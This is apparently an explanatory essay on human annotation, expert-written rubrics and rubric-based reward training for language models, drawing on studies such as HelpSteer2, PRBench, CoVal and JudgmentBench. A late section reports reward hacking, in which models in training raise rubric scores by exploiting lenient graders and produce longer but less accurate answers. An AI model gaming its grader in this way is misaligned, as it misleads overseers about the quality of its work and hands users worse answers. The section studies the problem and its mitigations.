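Scores for correctness were nearly identical to scores for helpfulness, and annotators who liked a response may simply have rated it highly on both. Annotators clearly didn't give every quality the same score, since scores for complexity and verbosity had little relation to scores for helpfulness. But that doesn't rule out the influence of a good impression, because calling a response complex or verbose isn't praise, so liking the response gives an annotator no reason to do it.

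If two annotators' helpfulness scores correlate at about 0.79, then by a rough calculation the averages from two separate groups of three annotators should correlate at about 0.92. Correctness and helpfulness scores correlated at 0.94, so the correctness scores resembled the helpfulness scores at least as closely as a second, independent set of helpfulness scores would have.

The correlation between helpfulness and correctness could be a halo effect, but wrong answers usually are unhelpful. The correlation was lower, at 0.85, in the original *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset of 37,000 responses. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to better models. Almost every response in HelpSteer2 was coherent, with an average score of 3.6 out of 4, so factual errors were the main thing that made a response less helpful. HelpSteer2 also averaged scores from several annotators, while the original used one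 annotator per response. Averaging removes noise that would otherwise weaken a correlation.

An experiment can separate these explanations better than a correlation can. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, had workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site score 50 restaurant reviews and 36 job applicants' profiles from 1 to 5. The criteria were coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. Workers scored a text on a single criterion in one version of the task and on all five at once in the other.

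Scores varied less when workers gave all five together, which is consistent with a halo effect. But these workers were also paid less per score (1 cent instead of 2), so they had less reason to think about each criterion. The separate scores may also have been affected by a halo effect, because a worker asked only about readability can still be influenced by an overall impression.

Judging qualities separately can also lower agreement. For *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026), two experts scored 30 reviews of scientific papers on 12 aspects and on overall quality. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.46 for overall quality and averaged 0.18 for the aspects. In response, the researchers wrote new guidelines with six dimensions. Thirty reviews are few, but in HelpSteer2, agreement was also much lower on coherence and complexity than on helpfulness. For coherence, some of the drop is a side effect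 of nearly everyone giving high scores, which lowers kappa.

The extra scores did little to help reward models choose between two responses. Wang and colleagues had argued that predicting verbosity separately would stop a reward model from mistaking length for quality. But in the later matched test, the model trained on all five qualities scored 92.4 on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0 of the model trained on helpfulness alone. Separate scores are more useful for giving people control over a finished model. A Llama 2 model trained on the original *HelpSteer* ratings let users set how verbose and complex its answers should be, which it couldn't have learned from a single helpfulness score.

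## What does it take to write a good rubric?

Annotators who score qualities such as correctness use the same label for every prompt, so they still have to decide what a correct answer to each question would contain. When they write a rubric, they record that decision as a list of what a good response to the prompt should include or avoid.

### Why companies pay experts to write criteria

Chen, Han and colleagues explain in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) that the success of automatic checks in maths and code exposed the lack of similar checks for open-ended tasks. Most professional work is open-ended. A program can't check whether a letter to a landlord gives sound legal advice, or whether a reply to a worried parent is safe.

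Many experts judge responses to such requests directly, but a written criterion also records the reason for a judgement. A model grader can then apply the criterion to every response that the model in training gives to a given prompt. Rubrics as Rewards, a method from 2025, uses the resulting score as the reward. But most of these rubrics fit only one prompt, so the expert has to write a new list for each.

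Mercor supplies experts to AI developers. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold describes the work that Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, does through the company. Chiao draws on cases from her career and asks questions as a patient or a doctor would. Mercor's experts then grade the responses with a rubric they wrote after consulting others in their field.

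### From a prompt to a weighted list

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) describe the task in detail in *PRBench*. They work at Scale AI, which sells this kind of annotation, and built a test of legal and financial reasoning with 182 professionals. Those working on law had a law degree, and those working on finance had a master's degree, a professional qualification as a financial analyst or at least six years' experience.

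The expert starts by writing a realistic prompt. Akyürek and colleagues asked for questions that the experts, their colleagues or their clients would want answered, and discouraged exam questions. They also encouraged experts to hint at which country's or state's law applied, because a legal question often has no single right answer unless the jurisdiction is known. In about 30% of cases, the expert chatted with a model for several turns to build background.

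The expert then works out what an ideal answer would contain. Some projects ask the expert to write out this answer in full, while Akyürek and colleagues asked only that the criteria together cover every aspect of a perfect response. Their experts wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each prompt.

The expert then weighted each criterion by choosing one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and a whole number within that level. A response fails if it doesn't meet a criterion weighted 8 to 10, while criteria weighted 1 to 3 are optional extras. Negative weights, down to −10, penalize things that a good response wouldn't contain, such as a discussion of an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

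Finally, a second expert reviewed and edited the list and sent comments to the first. Software also checked whether the criteria followed the project's rules.

### Turning "is helpful" into a rubric

Suppose a customer tells a shop that a £40 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop refunds customers in full within five working days of receiving the faulty item, and it supplies a prepaid return label. A grader who is told only to check whether the reply "is helpful" has to decide alone what helpful means. A rubric could replace that one criterion with five:

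| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that the customer will get the full £40 back | +10 |
| States that the refund will arrive within five working days of the shop receiving the kettle | +8 |
| Tells the customer to return the kettle with the prepaid label | +5 |
| Apologises for the broken kettle | +2 |
| Gives a date or period for the refund other than five working days after the shop receives the kettle | −8 |

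In Akyürek and colleagues' formula, the score is the sum of the weights of all the criteria that the response meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

The positive weights add up to 25. A reply that meets all four positive criteria and avoids the penalty scores 25/25, or 100%. If it leaves out when the money will arrive, it scores 17/25, or 68%. If it instead promises the money tomorrow, it also incurs the penalty and scores 9/25, or 36%. The rubric therefore scores a reply that invents a date lower than one that omits it.

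A criterion is checkable if different readers would agree on whether a response meets it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) instructs models that write rubrics not to use vague words such as "good" and "nice", and to set a clear boundary between pass and fail. This advice suits people who write rubrics just as well.

A self-contained criterion includes everything needed to check it. "States the correct refund period" is not self-contained, because the grader would have to know the shop's policy. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the grader sees only the response and a single criterion, without the original prompt. The penalty in the example therefore repeats the five working days.

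Each criterion should also test one thing. If the rubric said "apologises and explains how to return the kettle", the grader would have no right answer for a reply that did only one of these. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) also warns against splitting a single requirement into several criteria. It adds that a concise answer should be able to pass every criterion, so a rubric shouldn't demand length or detail that the user didn't ask for.

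Even professionals find it hard to limit each criterion to one requirement. One PRBench criterion, worth 10 points, requires the response to state four specific steps for a firm that is running short of cash. A response that states three of them earns the same score on this criterion as a response that states none.

Two criteria are duplicates if they reward or punish the same thing. Adding "tells the customer when to expect the money" would duplicate the second criterion in the table, since any reply that met the second would also meet the new one. The penalty for a wrong date isn't a duplicate, because a reply can fail to give the right date by giving no date at all.

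In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) remove duplicates less strictly. They have a model write criteria from several viewpoints and delete only those with identical wording. They argue that if several viewpoints produce a similar criterion, it is probably important. That may be true, but giving one criterion a higher weight would express its importance more openly.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) points out that yes-or-no criteria are easy to add up but coarse. For example, the kettle reply earns the same 2 points for a perfunctory apology as for a sincere one.

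### How far experts agree about the list

PRBench, by Akyürek and colleagues, follows the method of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that Arora and colleagues released in 2025. It uses HealthBench's scoring formula and also sets aside the hardest questions as a separate test. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 samples, or just under ten each, and Tkachenko and colleagues cite it as an example of a dataset that can require hundreds of physicians. PRBench's rubrics are longer, with 19,356 criteria for 1,100 questions, or nearly 18 each.

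To check the finished rubrics, Akyürek and colleagues asked experts who hadn't written the question to mark every criterion "agree" or "disagree", depending on whether it was accurate, relevant and well constructed. The experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

This figure shows that few criteria seemed wrong to another professional, but it isn't corrected for chance. Accepting a sensible criterion is also easier than coming up with it. Reviewers who tick items on a list aren't asked what is missing, and the check didn't measure whether two lawyers would write the same list for the same question.

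Experts agreed less when they applied the criteria. Two of them graded responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 prompts, marking whether each response met each criterion. Their average kappa was 0.59. Two of the three model graders agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, at 0.60, and the third was slightly worse, at 0.54. Akyürek and colleagues note that agreement among their experts, and between experts and models, was higher than HealthBench had reported on a related measure. Still, the criteria left considerable room for interpretation, even though the writers were told to make them objective.

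### When the public writes the criteria

A client may accept that a lawyer knows which law applies, but on other questions nobody has that kind of authority. Gold reports that Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* to write jokes and rubrics meant to make a model funnier. Mercor's chief executive said the difficulty was that people disagree about what is funny, and that humour varies from place to place.

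*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examined this kind of disagreement. About 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries each saw up to 20 value-laden prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write their own criteria, which nobody else rated.

Language models then removed unusable entries, such as "+1" or a demand to both stay neutral and take a side. This left 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each. The researchers published this full set and a shorter "core" set. For the core set, models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept up to four highly rated ones per prompt that didn't conflict.

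The full set shows where people disagree. One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. One criterion was that the response should state a clear moral objection, and another was that it should have a neutral, non-judgemental tone. Participants gave both criteria a positive average rating. The core set includes neither. Its criteria are that the response should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership and avoid encouraging job adverts aimed only at men.

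The core rubric has no contradictions, but it gives no guidance on whether to scold the manager. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core set often reflects the dominant views among their participants. The rubric also gives every criterion equal weight, so for a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, using simple analogies counts as much as giving factual, cited advantages.

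The researchers tested the rubrics on new responses to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people, 297 of whom hadn't taken part before. When a rubric scored one response higher than another, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the same order. Some of this difference is expected, because averaging removes individual quirks and no single score can match people who want opposite things.

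The core and full rubrics did almost equally well and ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, so four criteria predicted most of what 15 did, at least for these responses. The longer list is more useful as a record of what people disagreed about. A response that tried to satisfy every criterion on it would often be too long, and in some cases no response could satisfy them all.

### Do people know what they want before they see it?

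Hitzig and colleagues' participants wrote their criteria after reading four responses. Other projects forbid this. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had annotators write criteria from the prompt alone, so that features of a particular response wouldn't influence the criteria. This approach assumes that people can say in advance what they will value.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found reasons to doubt this. They watched as nine people who build products with language models tested a system that extracted names from tweets. A tool suggested criteria, which the participants could edit. The participants then marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool used these marks to choose automatic checks.

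Grading changed the participants' minds about the criteria. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants, for example, had a criterion that the extracted names be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output with even one exception. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns.

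People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant in their study said. Some participants went back to change earlier grades. Another gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their previous grades.

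Some of these changes are improvements, but others may not be. Someone who notices a new kind of mistake has learned something about the task, but someone who relaxes a rule because the model keeps breaking it may have either realised that the rule was too strict or got used to poor work. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after evaluating outputs, and asks how much of this is a real change in standards and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs they saw.

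Shankar and colleagues' study was small, and a software developer with an unfamiliar task may have less settled standards than a doctor with 20 years' experience. But Chiao's account of her work suggests that she too recognises some problems only when she reads a response, such as a sentence she thinks could be misleading or alarmist. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers, who know their subject, often revise a marking scheme after seeing students' mistakes.

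A sensible procedure is to write the criteria first, try them on a varied set of responses, revise them and then regrade the earlier responses. Zhang and colleagues did part of this. Their annotators never saw the responses that the rubrics would judge, but the researchers tested the finished rubrics on other responses. The criteria may need testing again when models change, because new models make new mistakes and their responses may all meet a criterion that used to separate good responses from bad ones.

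### Can a model write the rubric instead?

Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics written by humans with rubrics written by models. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a senior reviewer combined the lists, usually into four to six criteria. Model graders then chose the better of two responses using either this rubric or one written by a model. Graders that wrote their own rubrics chose correctly about 58% of the time, and human rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

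The models were good at turning explicit instructions into criteria, but often missed what a person would take for granted. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user doesn't mention them.

The gap is probably smaller for ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. The graders also included models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since outperformed.

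Fu and colleagues give an example of how a model-written rubric can go wrong. A user asks for an analysis of the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ, too many to cover in one answer. When a model wrote criteria from a single, general viewpoint, the rubric rewarded listing and describing every company. When the same method drew on five viewpoints, including those of a user, an expert and a teacher, the rubric rewarded admitting that the request was impractical and proposing a narrower scope. Judgments based on rubrics from several viewpoints also favored the better response more often in three standard tests.

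*RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human ones and found little overlap in wording and only moderate overlap in meaning. It also reports that models missed criteria grounded in clinical practice. Showing the model human rubrics for similar questions helped. But a rubric can differ from an expert's and still be good, so low overlap is weaker evidence against model-written rubrics than finding that they lead to wrong choices between responses.

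*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three kinds of rubric for research questions, and the human-written ones did worst. They won 28% of their matches, compared with 40% for rubrics written by a language model and 70% for rubrics from the researchers' own method, which extracts useful points from many reports on the same question and merges them. The human rubrics came from an earlier dataset, so the result doesn't show what their writers could have done with the same reports. It does fit the evidence on criteria drift, since the best rubrics were based on actual answers.

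Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI, a competitor of Mercor, also use sample responses. Their software has a model write five rubrics and collects responses from a stronger and a weaker model. If 80% of the stronger model's responses and 50% of the weaker model's meet a criterion, the criterion has an "edge" of 0.30. The software keeps the rubric with the highest average edge, adds criteria to fill gaps, and deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10, because these favor the weaker model's responses. It also deletes criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy.

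The resulting rubrics ranked responses more like expert rubrics did, aligning 9% more closely than the best competing automatic method. Because expert rubrics were the standard in most of these tests, a model-written rubric that included a valid criterion the experts had missed would score lower for it. The results therefore can't show whether models now write better rubrics than experts. Experts could use the same check on their own criteria, since it needs only a few sample responses and a grader.

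Many projects will probably combine the two, with a model writing a first draft and an expert correcting it. Eight of the nine participants in Shankar and colleagues' study were pleased with the criteria the tool suggested, and one said they helped with writer's block. But Hitzig and colleagues warn that ready-made criteria can anchor people's answers. An expert reading a model's draft can see and remove a wrong criterion, but nothing in the draft prompts them to add a missing one.

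## Does scoring against a rubric make judgements better?

A rubric divides one large judgement into several small ones, which a formula must then combine. The usual formula, also used for the kettle scores, adds up the weights of the criteria met, including penalties, and divides the total by the sum of the positive weights.

The result looks objective, but it can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose a shop scores two refund emails against four criteria:

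| Criterion | Weight | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the amount of the refund | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when the money will arrive | +3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to return the item | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Promises a voucher that the shop doesn't offer | −4 | No | Yes |

The positive weights add up to 10. Email A scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7, and email B scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 4) / 10, or 0.6, so A wins. If the penalty were −3, they would tie, and if it were −2, B would win with 0.8.

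Whoever wrote the rubric therefore chose the winner by deciding how bad a false promise is compared with leaving out a date. Two graders could agree on every criterion and never notice that a weight was wrong. Weights matter less when one response does at least as well as the other on every criterion. Without the voucher, email B would meet every criterion that A meets and one more, so it would win under any positive weights.

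*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a scoring program that raises any negative score to 0. An email that only explained how to return the item and promised the voucher would score −0.2, but the program would record 0, the same as for a blank email.

### Attorneys with and without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* (2026) tested whether rubric scores or pairwise comparisons identify good work better. Its researchers came from Stanford, Snorkel AI (a data company) and Harvey (which makes AI tools for lawyers). They took 30 tasks from Harvey's collection of realistic commercial legal work, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or a checklist for closing a share purchase. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

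To compare the methods, the researchers needed responses whose order of quality they already knew. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses at three levels by asking for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities at once, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level for every task, so different attorneys mostly saw different texts.

The 51 practising attorneys had a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, an attorney received one response from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in three pairs. The method alternated from one task to the next. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. About 17 attorneys judged each task with each method.

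The researchers averaged the rubric scores at each level and used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the comparisons into a ranking. They measured how closely each method's order matched the intended one with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Over the 30 tasks, the average correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.92 minutes each, against 4.74 for a rubric score.

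The share of tasks on which each method put two levels in the right order makes the gap easier to picture:

| Levels | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 60% | 93% |
| Excellent above good | 53% | 83% |
| Excellent above intermediate | 57% | 97% |

The rubric scores were hardly better than guesses, which would be right about half the time. Differences in leniency between attorneys can't explain this, because every attorney who used a rubric scored all three levels.

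The correlation for comparisons also depends on pooling many attorneys' judgements. When the researchers used only the faster or only the slower half of the completed tasks, it fell to about 0.7. A developer who pays for one comparison per pair, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, shouldn't expect a correlation of 0.9.

The time saved by comparing responses instead of scoring them would shrink with more responses to judge. At the attorneys' speed, scoring ten responses would take about 47 minutes, while comparing all 45 possible pairs would take about 86. A developer could leave out many of the pairs.

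### Was the test fair to rubrics?

The intended order is only as reliable as the prompts that produced it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to pick the better of two responses, it chose the excellent one over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one over the intermediate one in 67. An attorney who disagreed with the intended order on a pair may therefore have been right. But this problem affects both methods, and the comparisons still recovered the intended order.

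A more serious concern is that the test may have favoured comparisons over rubrics. All six qualities rose and fell together, so an attorney who noticed any one of them could get the order right. The researchers acknowledge that the prompts may also have left stylistic clues, which a reader can notice without considering the legal substance. In real work, one memo may be thorough but unclear and another precise but shallow, and a rubric might handle such trade-offs better.

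The rubrics also predated the three levels, so they weren't written to detect greater depth or nuance. They awarded points for particular elements of structure, style and substance, and one had only two criteria. The researchers considered whether high marks for most responses had hidden the differences, but the attorneys' scores were widely spread. Some of that spread may be due to disagreement between attorneys. When more than one attorney scored the same response, their agreement was moderate, at 0.442.

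Finally, no attorney used both methods on the same task. The two methods' averages are still comparable because the researchers assigned the tasks in random order. But they couldn't measure how often a person would reverse a verdict after switching methods, which Dsouza and Kovatchev could do with their annotators.

The result is good evidence that an existing rubric can be a poor summary of the overall quality of legal work. It is much weaker evidence about whether a rubric can catch a specific fault. The researchers argue for keeping rubrics for that purpose, because they can show why one response is better and let others check each criterion. They recommend comparisons as the default for legal evaluations, with rubrics when someone needs a diagnosis. They also suggest letting people consult a rubric while they compare. A shop that wants to know how often its chatbot promises vouchers that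 don't exist needs a criterion for that, even if people can rank the emails well without one.

### Rubrics for model graders

GPT-5.4 also did worse with a rubric. When it judged the same legal work, its comparisons correlated with the intended order at 0.421, but its rubric scores correlated at −0.250, so they tended to reverse that order.

Yet human-written rubrics raised model graders' accuracy by about 27 percentage points in *RubricBench*. The contrast may be due to the kind of difference between the responses. It is easier to write a criterion that checks whether a tour for elderly people includes rest breaks than one that separates good legal analysis from excellent.

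Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, also found that rubrics helped. Graders compared pairs of medical answers, one approved by practitioners and one altered by the researchers. Grader models of every size tested picked the approved answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest improved most. Here too the answers differed in specific ways, because the researchers had edited one answer in each pair.

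How the grader uses the rubric also matters. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested five methods on work that experts had already graded, including school essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. Giving the grader a single rubric and asking for one score worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separately graded criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods.

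By default, Rao and Callison-Burch's program instead makes a separate request to the grader for each criterion, to limit the halo effect and stop the grader from confusing one quality with another. The two choices serve somewhat different aims. Dev and colleagues measured how close the final score came to an expert's, and an expert may not add up criteria mechanically. A single score can match the expert's better, but it doesn't show which criterion the response failed.

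### From a score to a training reward

*JudgmentBench* tested rubrics only for evaluation, and a method that ranks responses less accurately can still be better for training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, cites a checklist-based grader that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but produced better language models when used for training.

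A common form of rubric training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a model grader scores them all. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the two refund emails made up the whole group, the average would be 0.65 and the model would learn to write emails like A. With the smaller penalty, the average would be 0.75 and the model would learn to write emails like B, including the voucher.

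Only score differences within a group affect what the model learns. If every email in the group promises a voucher, the penalty lowers all the scores equally and doesn't discourage the promise. The model also learns nothing from a criterion that every response already meets.

Gunjal and colleagues used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. Because expert rubrics were scarce, other OpenAI models wrote the criteria from a reference answer to each prompt. These models also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid.

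The researchers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In one, the grader checked each criterion and a program combined the results with fixed weights. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall, which fits the RAND result. Training with it beat training with a 1-to-10 score given without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A generic rubric used for every prompt did worse than prompt-specific ones because it missed what each prompt required.

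A further experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and another 1,000 for testing. It helps to separate the value of a rubric from the value of the knowledge in it:

| What the grader used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
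| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the grader a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2, so much of the gain came from knowing what a good answer contains. Human-written rubrics did about as well as the best model-written ones, which had the advantage of a reference answer.

The weights mattered little. In a test with model-written rubrics, the trained model scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% without the importance labels. Weights decide the winner only when each response is better on a different criterion, as with the two emails, and such cases may partly cancel out over thousands of prompts. Removing the pitfalls made no difference either. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the models that wrote the rubrics couldn't predict which mistakes to penalise, and that doing so may require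 human experience.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the HealthBench gains. HealthBench scores responses with rubrics, as the training did, so the training resembled the test. GPT-4o-mini also graded both, so a model could have improved its score by learning what this grader accepts. The gain was smaller on the multiple-choice test, which avoids both problems.

In a small experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts with complicated instructions. Each prompt had about seven criteria that experts had checked, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the responses against them. On 81 prompts not used in training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 by step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45.

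The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still failed some about content and facts. This is plausible, since a small model can learn to use the requested headings more easily than it can learn missing facts. Its answers were a third shorter at step 25 than before training, so the improvement didn't come from padding.

Even the gain at step 25 is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch chose that step because it scored highest of the ten they checked, and they measured the improvement on the same 81 prompts they had used to choose it. When they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the score rose by only 0.023, which could be due to chance. The number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 with the original grader, but only from 25 to 26 with GPT-5.4-mini and the new responses.

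### Meeting the criteria without getting better

A model in training can raise its score without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens with rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The team, based at Scale AI like Gunjal and colleagues, trained a similar Qwen model on medical and science prompts. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others, which is more accurate but costs more. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the grades without influencing the training.

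At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts, so by the end most of the model's apparent new progress was unearned. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

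HealthBench gave similar results. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Its training reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have continued training.

The graders made three kinds of mistake, each accounting for roughly a third of the undeserved credit. The examples here are for refund emails:

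| Mistake | Criterion | What the grader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | Gives the amount and the date | An email that gives only the amount |
| Treating something implied as stated | Says that the money will go to the original card | An email that doesn't mention where the money will go |
| Accepting something related | Gives the refund period | An email that says refunds are usually quick |

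The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. The first kind of mistake is another reason to put only one requirement in each criterion.

Better grading doesn't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. *Checking the Checkers* reports that judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts, even when the trained model had been trained with the stronger grader. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The improvement was mostly on criteria about whether a response contains something, and a model can meet more of these by saying more. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such criteria were associated with longer responses that made more claims, and that judges without a rubric tended to rate these responses lower. This is a correlation, so other changes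 in the responses may have contributed.

The judges without a rubric were also models, and could have been biased towards short answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on their overall impressions. It used one model grader to apply two sets of medical criteria to the same responses. After rubric training, the responses did better on criteria about coverage but worse on physicians' criteria that the training hadn't used. One answer to "My baby has a fever" was over 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message.

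A rising total score can also hide a decline in some of the qualities the rubric measures. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found this in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* when they grouped criteria by the quality they measure. If a rubric has eight criteria about completeness and one about clarity, a model can gain more by adding detail than by writing clearly, even if nobody intended to weight completeness so heavily.

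### Attempts to fix it

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the answers get worse, but a developer needs a way to recognise that point. Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write responses while it can see the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those same responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the three checkers' scores peaked. The method doesn't require an expensive panel of graders, but it measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric omits.

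Other remedies change the rubric. Shan and Shao describe reward hacking as overfitting to one imperfect version of what people want. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) addresses this by leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies between steps. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric during training in response to what the model writes, much as Shankar and colleagues' participants changed their criteria after seeing outputs. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training starts.

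Xia and colleagues propose two changes. The first compares responses on each quality separately, so that a quality with many criteria doesn't dominate. The second uses overall preferences to recover qualities that the rubric doesn't mention. They report that the second generally produced better responses than training on a single reward or on the sum of several. It is also an example of the combination that the legal study recommends exploring, in which a rubric records the reasons for a judgement and a comparison captures what the rubric missed.

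Most of this research uses models to judge whether a remedy has worked, and those models can be fooled too. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when researchers used graders that reason before giving a score, the trained model's responses also fooled the stronger grader meant to detect reward hacking. Developers therefore need people to read some responses without the rubric and say which they would rather receive.

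## What do annotators catch, and miss, when they mark errors and correct responses?

Knowing which response people would rather receive doesn't tell a developer what was wrong with the other one. To find out, developers ask annotators to mark the faulty words, say whether the response broke a stated rule, or rewrite it. Suppose a shop pays refunds within five working days, but its chatbot tells a customer that the money will arrive tomorrow. Each task records this mistake differently:

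| Task | What the annotator records | What a model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the faulty words | "Will arrive tomorrow" is false | To predict where a response goes wrong, and how |
| Judging a rule | The reply broke the rule against promising dates that the shop hasn't confirmed | To predict whether a response breaks that rule |
| Rewriting | "Will arrive within five working days" | To write the corrected reply and to prefer it to the original |

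All of this depends on the annotator noticing the mistake. Someone who doesn't know the shop's policy has no reason to object to "tomorrow".

### Marking the faulty words

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers mark errors in answers to factual questions. The workers saw reference passages beside each answer and looked for three kinds of error: text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent; facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support; and missing information.

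When two workers marked the same answers, they seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentence contained a factual error. For the same mistake, one person might mark only the word "tomorrow" and another the whole sentence. Wu and colleagues therefore trained three reward models to score, respectively, the facts in each sentence, the relevance of each part of a sentence, and the completeness of the whole answer. Workers also agreed more about each kind of fault than about which of two answers was better, probably because the faults had more concrete definitions.

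In ordinary training on preferences, the model receives one reward at the end of its response. Here it receives rewards along the way. The reward at token t is:

r_t = Σ w_k × R_k(segment ending at t) − β × log(P(token) / P_start(token))

R_k is the score from reward model k, and w_k is the weight the developer gives it. A reward model contributes only at the end of a segment it scores. The last term penalizes moving too far from the starting model, which helps keep the text fluent.

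Wu and colleagues illustrate the idea with an answer about boiling water at high altitude. The first sentence of the answer wrongly claims that water takes longer to boil there. It scores 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for facts, for a total of −0.2 if every weight is 1. The second sentence correctly gives a lower boiling point and scores 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for facts, for a total of 0.8. The model gets another 0.3 for completeness at the end. In the same example, a reward model trained on preferences gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35, which doesn't distinguish the true sentence from the false one.

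Training with the detailed rewards produced better answers on all three kinds of fault than training on the same workers' comparisons. To test how much location matters by itself, the researchers separately trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity detector in place of new annotations. The average toxicity of the most toxic of four responses fell from 0.192 to 0.130 when the detector scored whole responses, and to 0.081 when it scored each sentence. The models were small even for 2023, so the size of the benefit may differ today.

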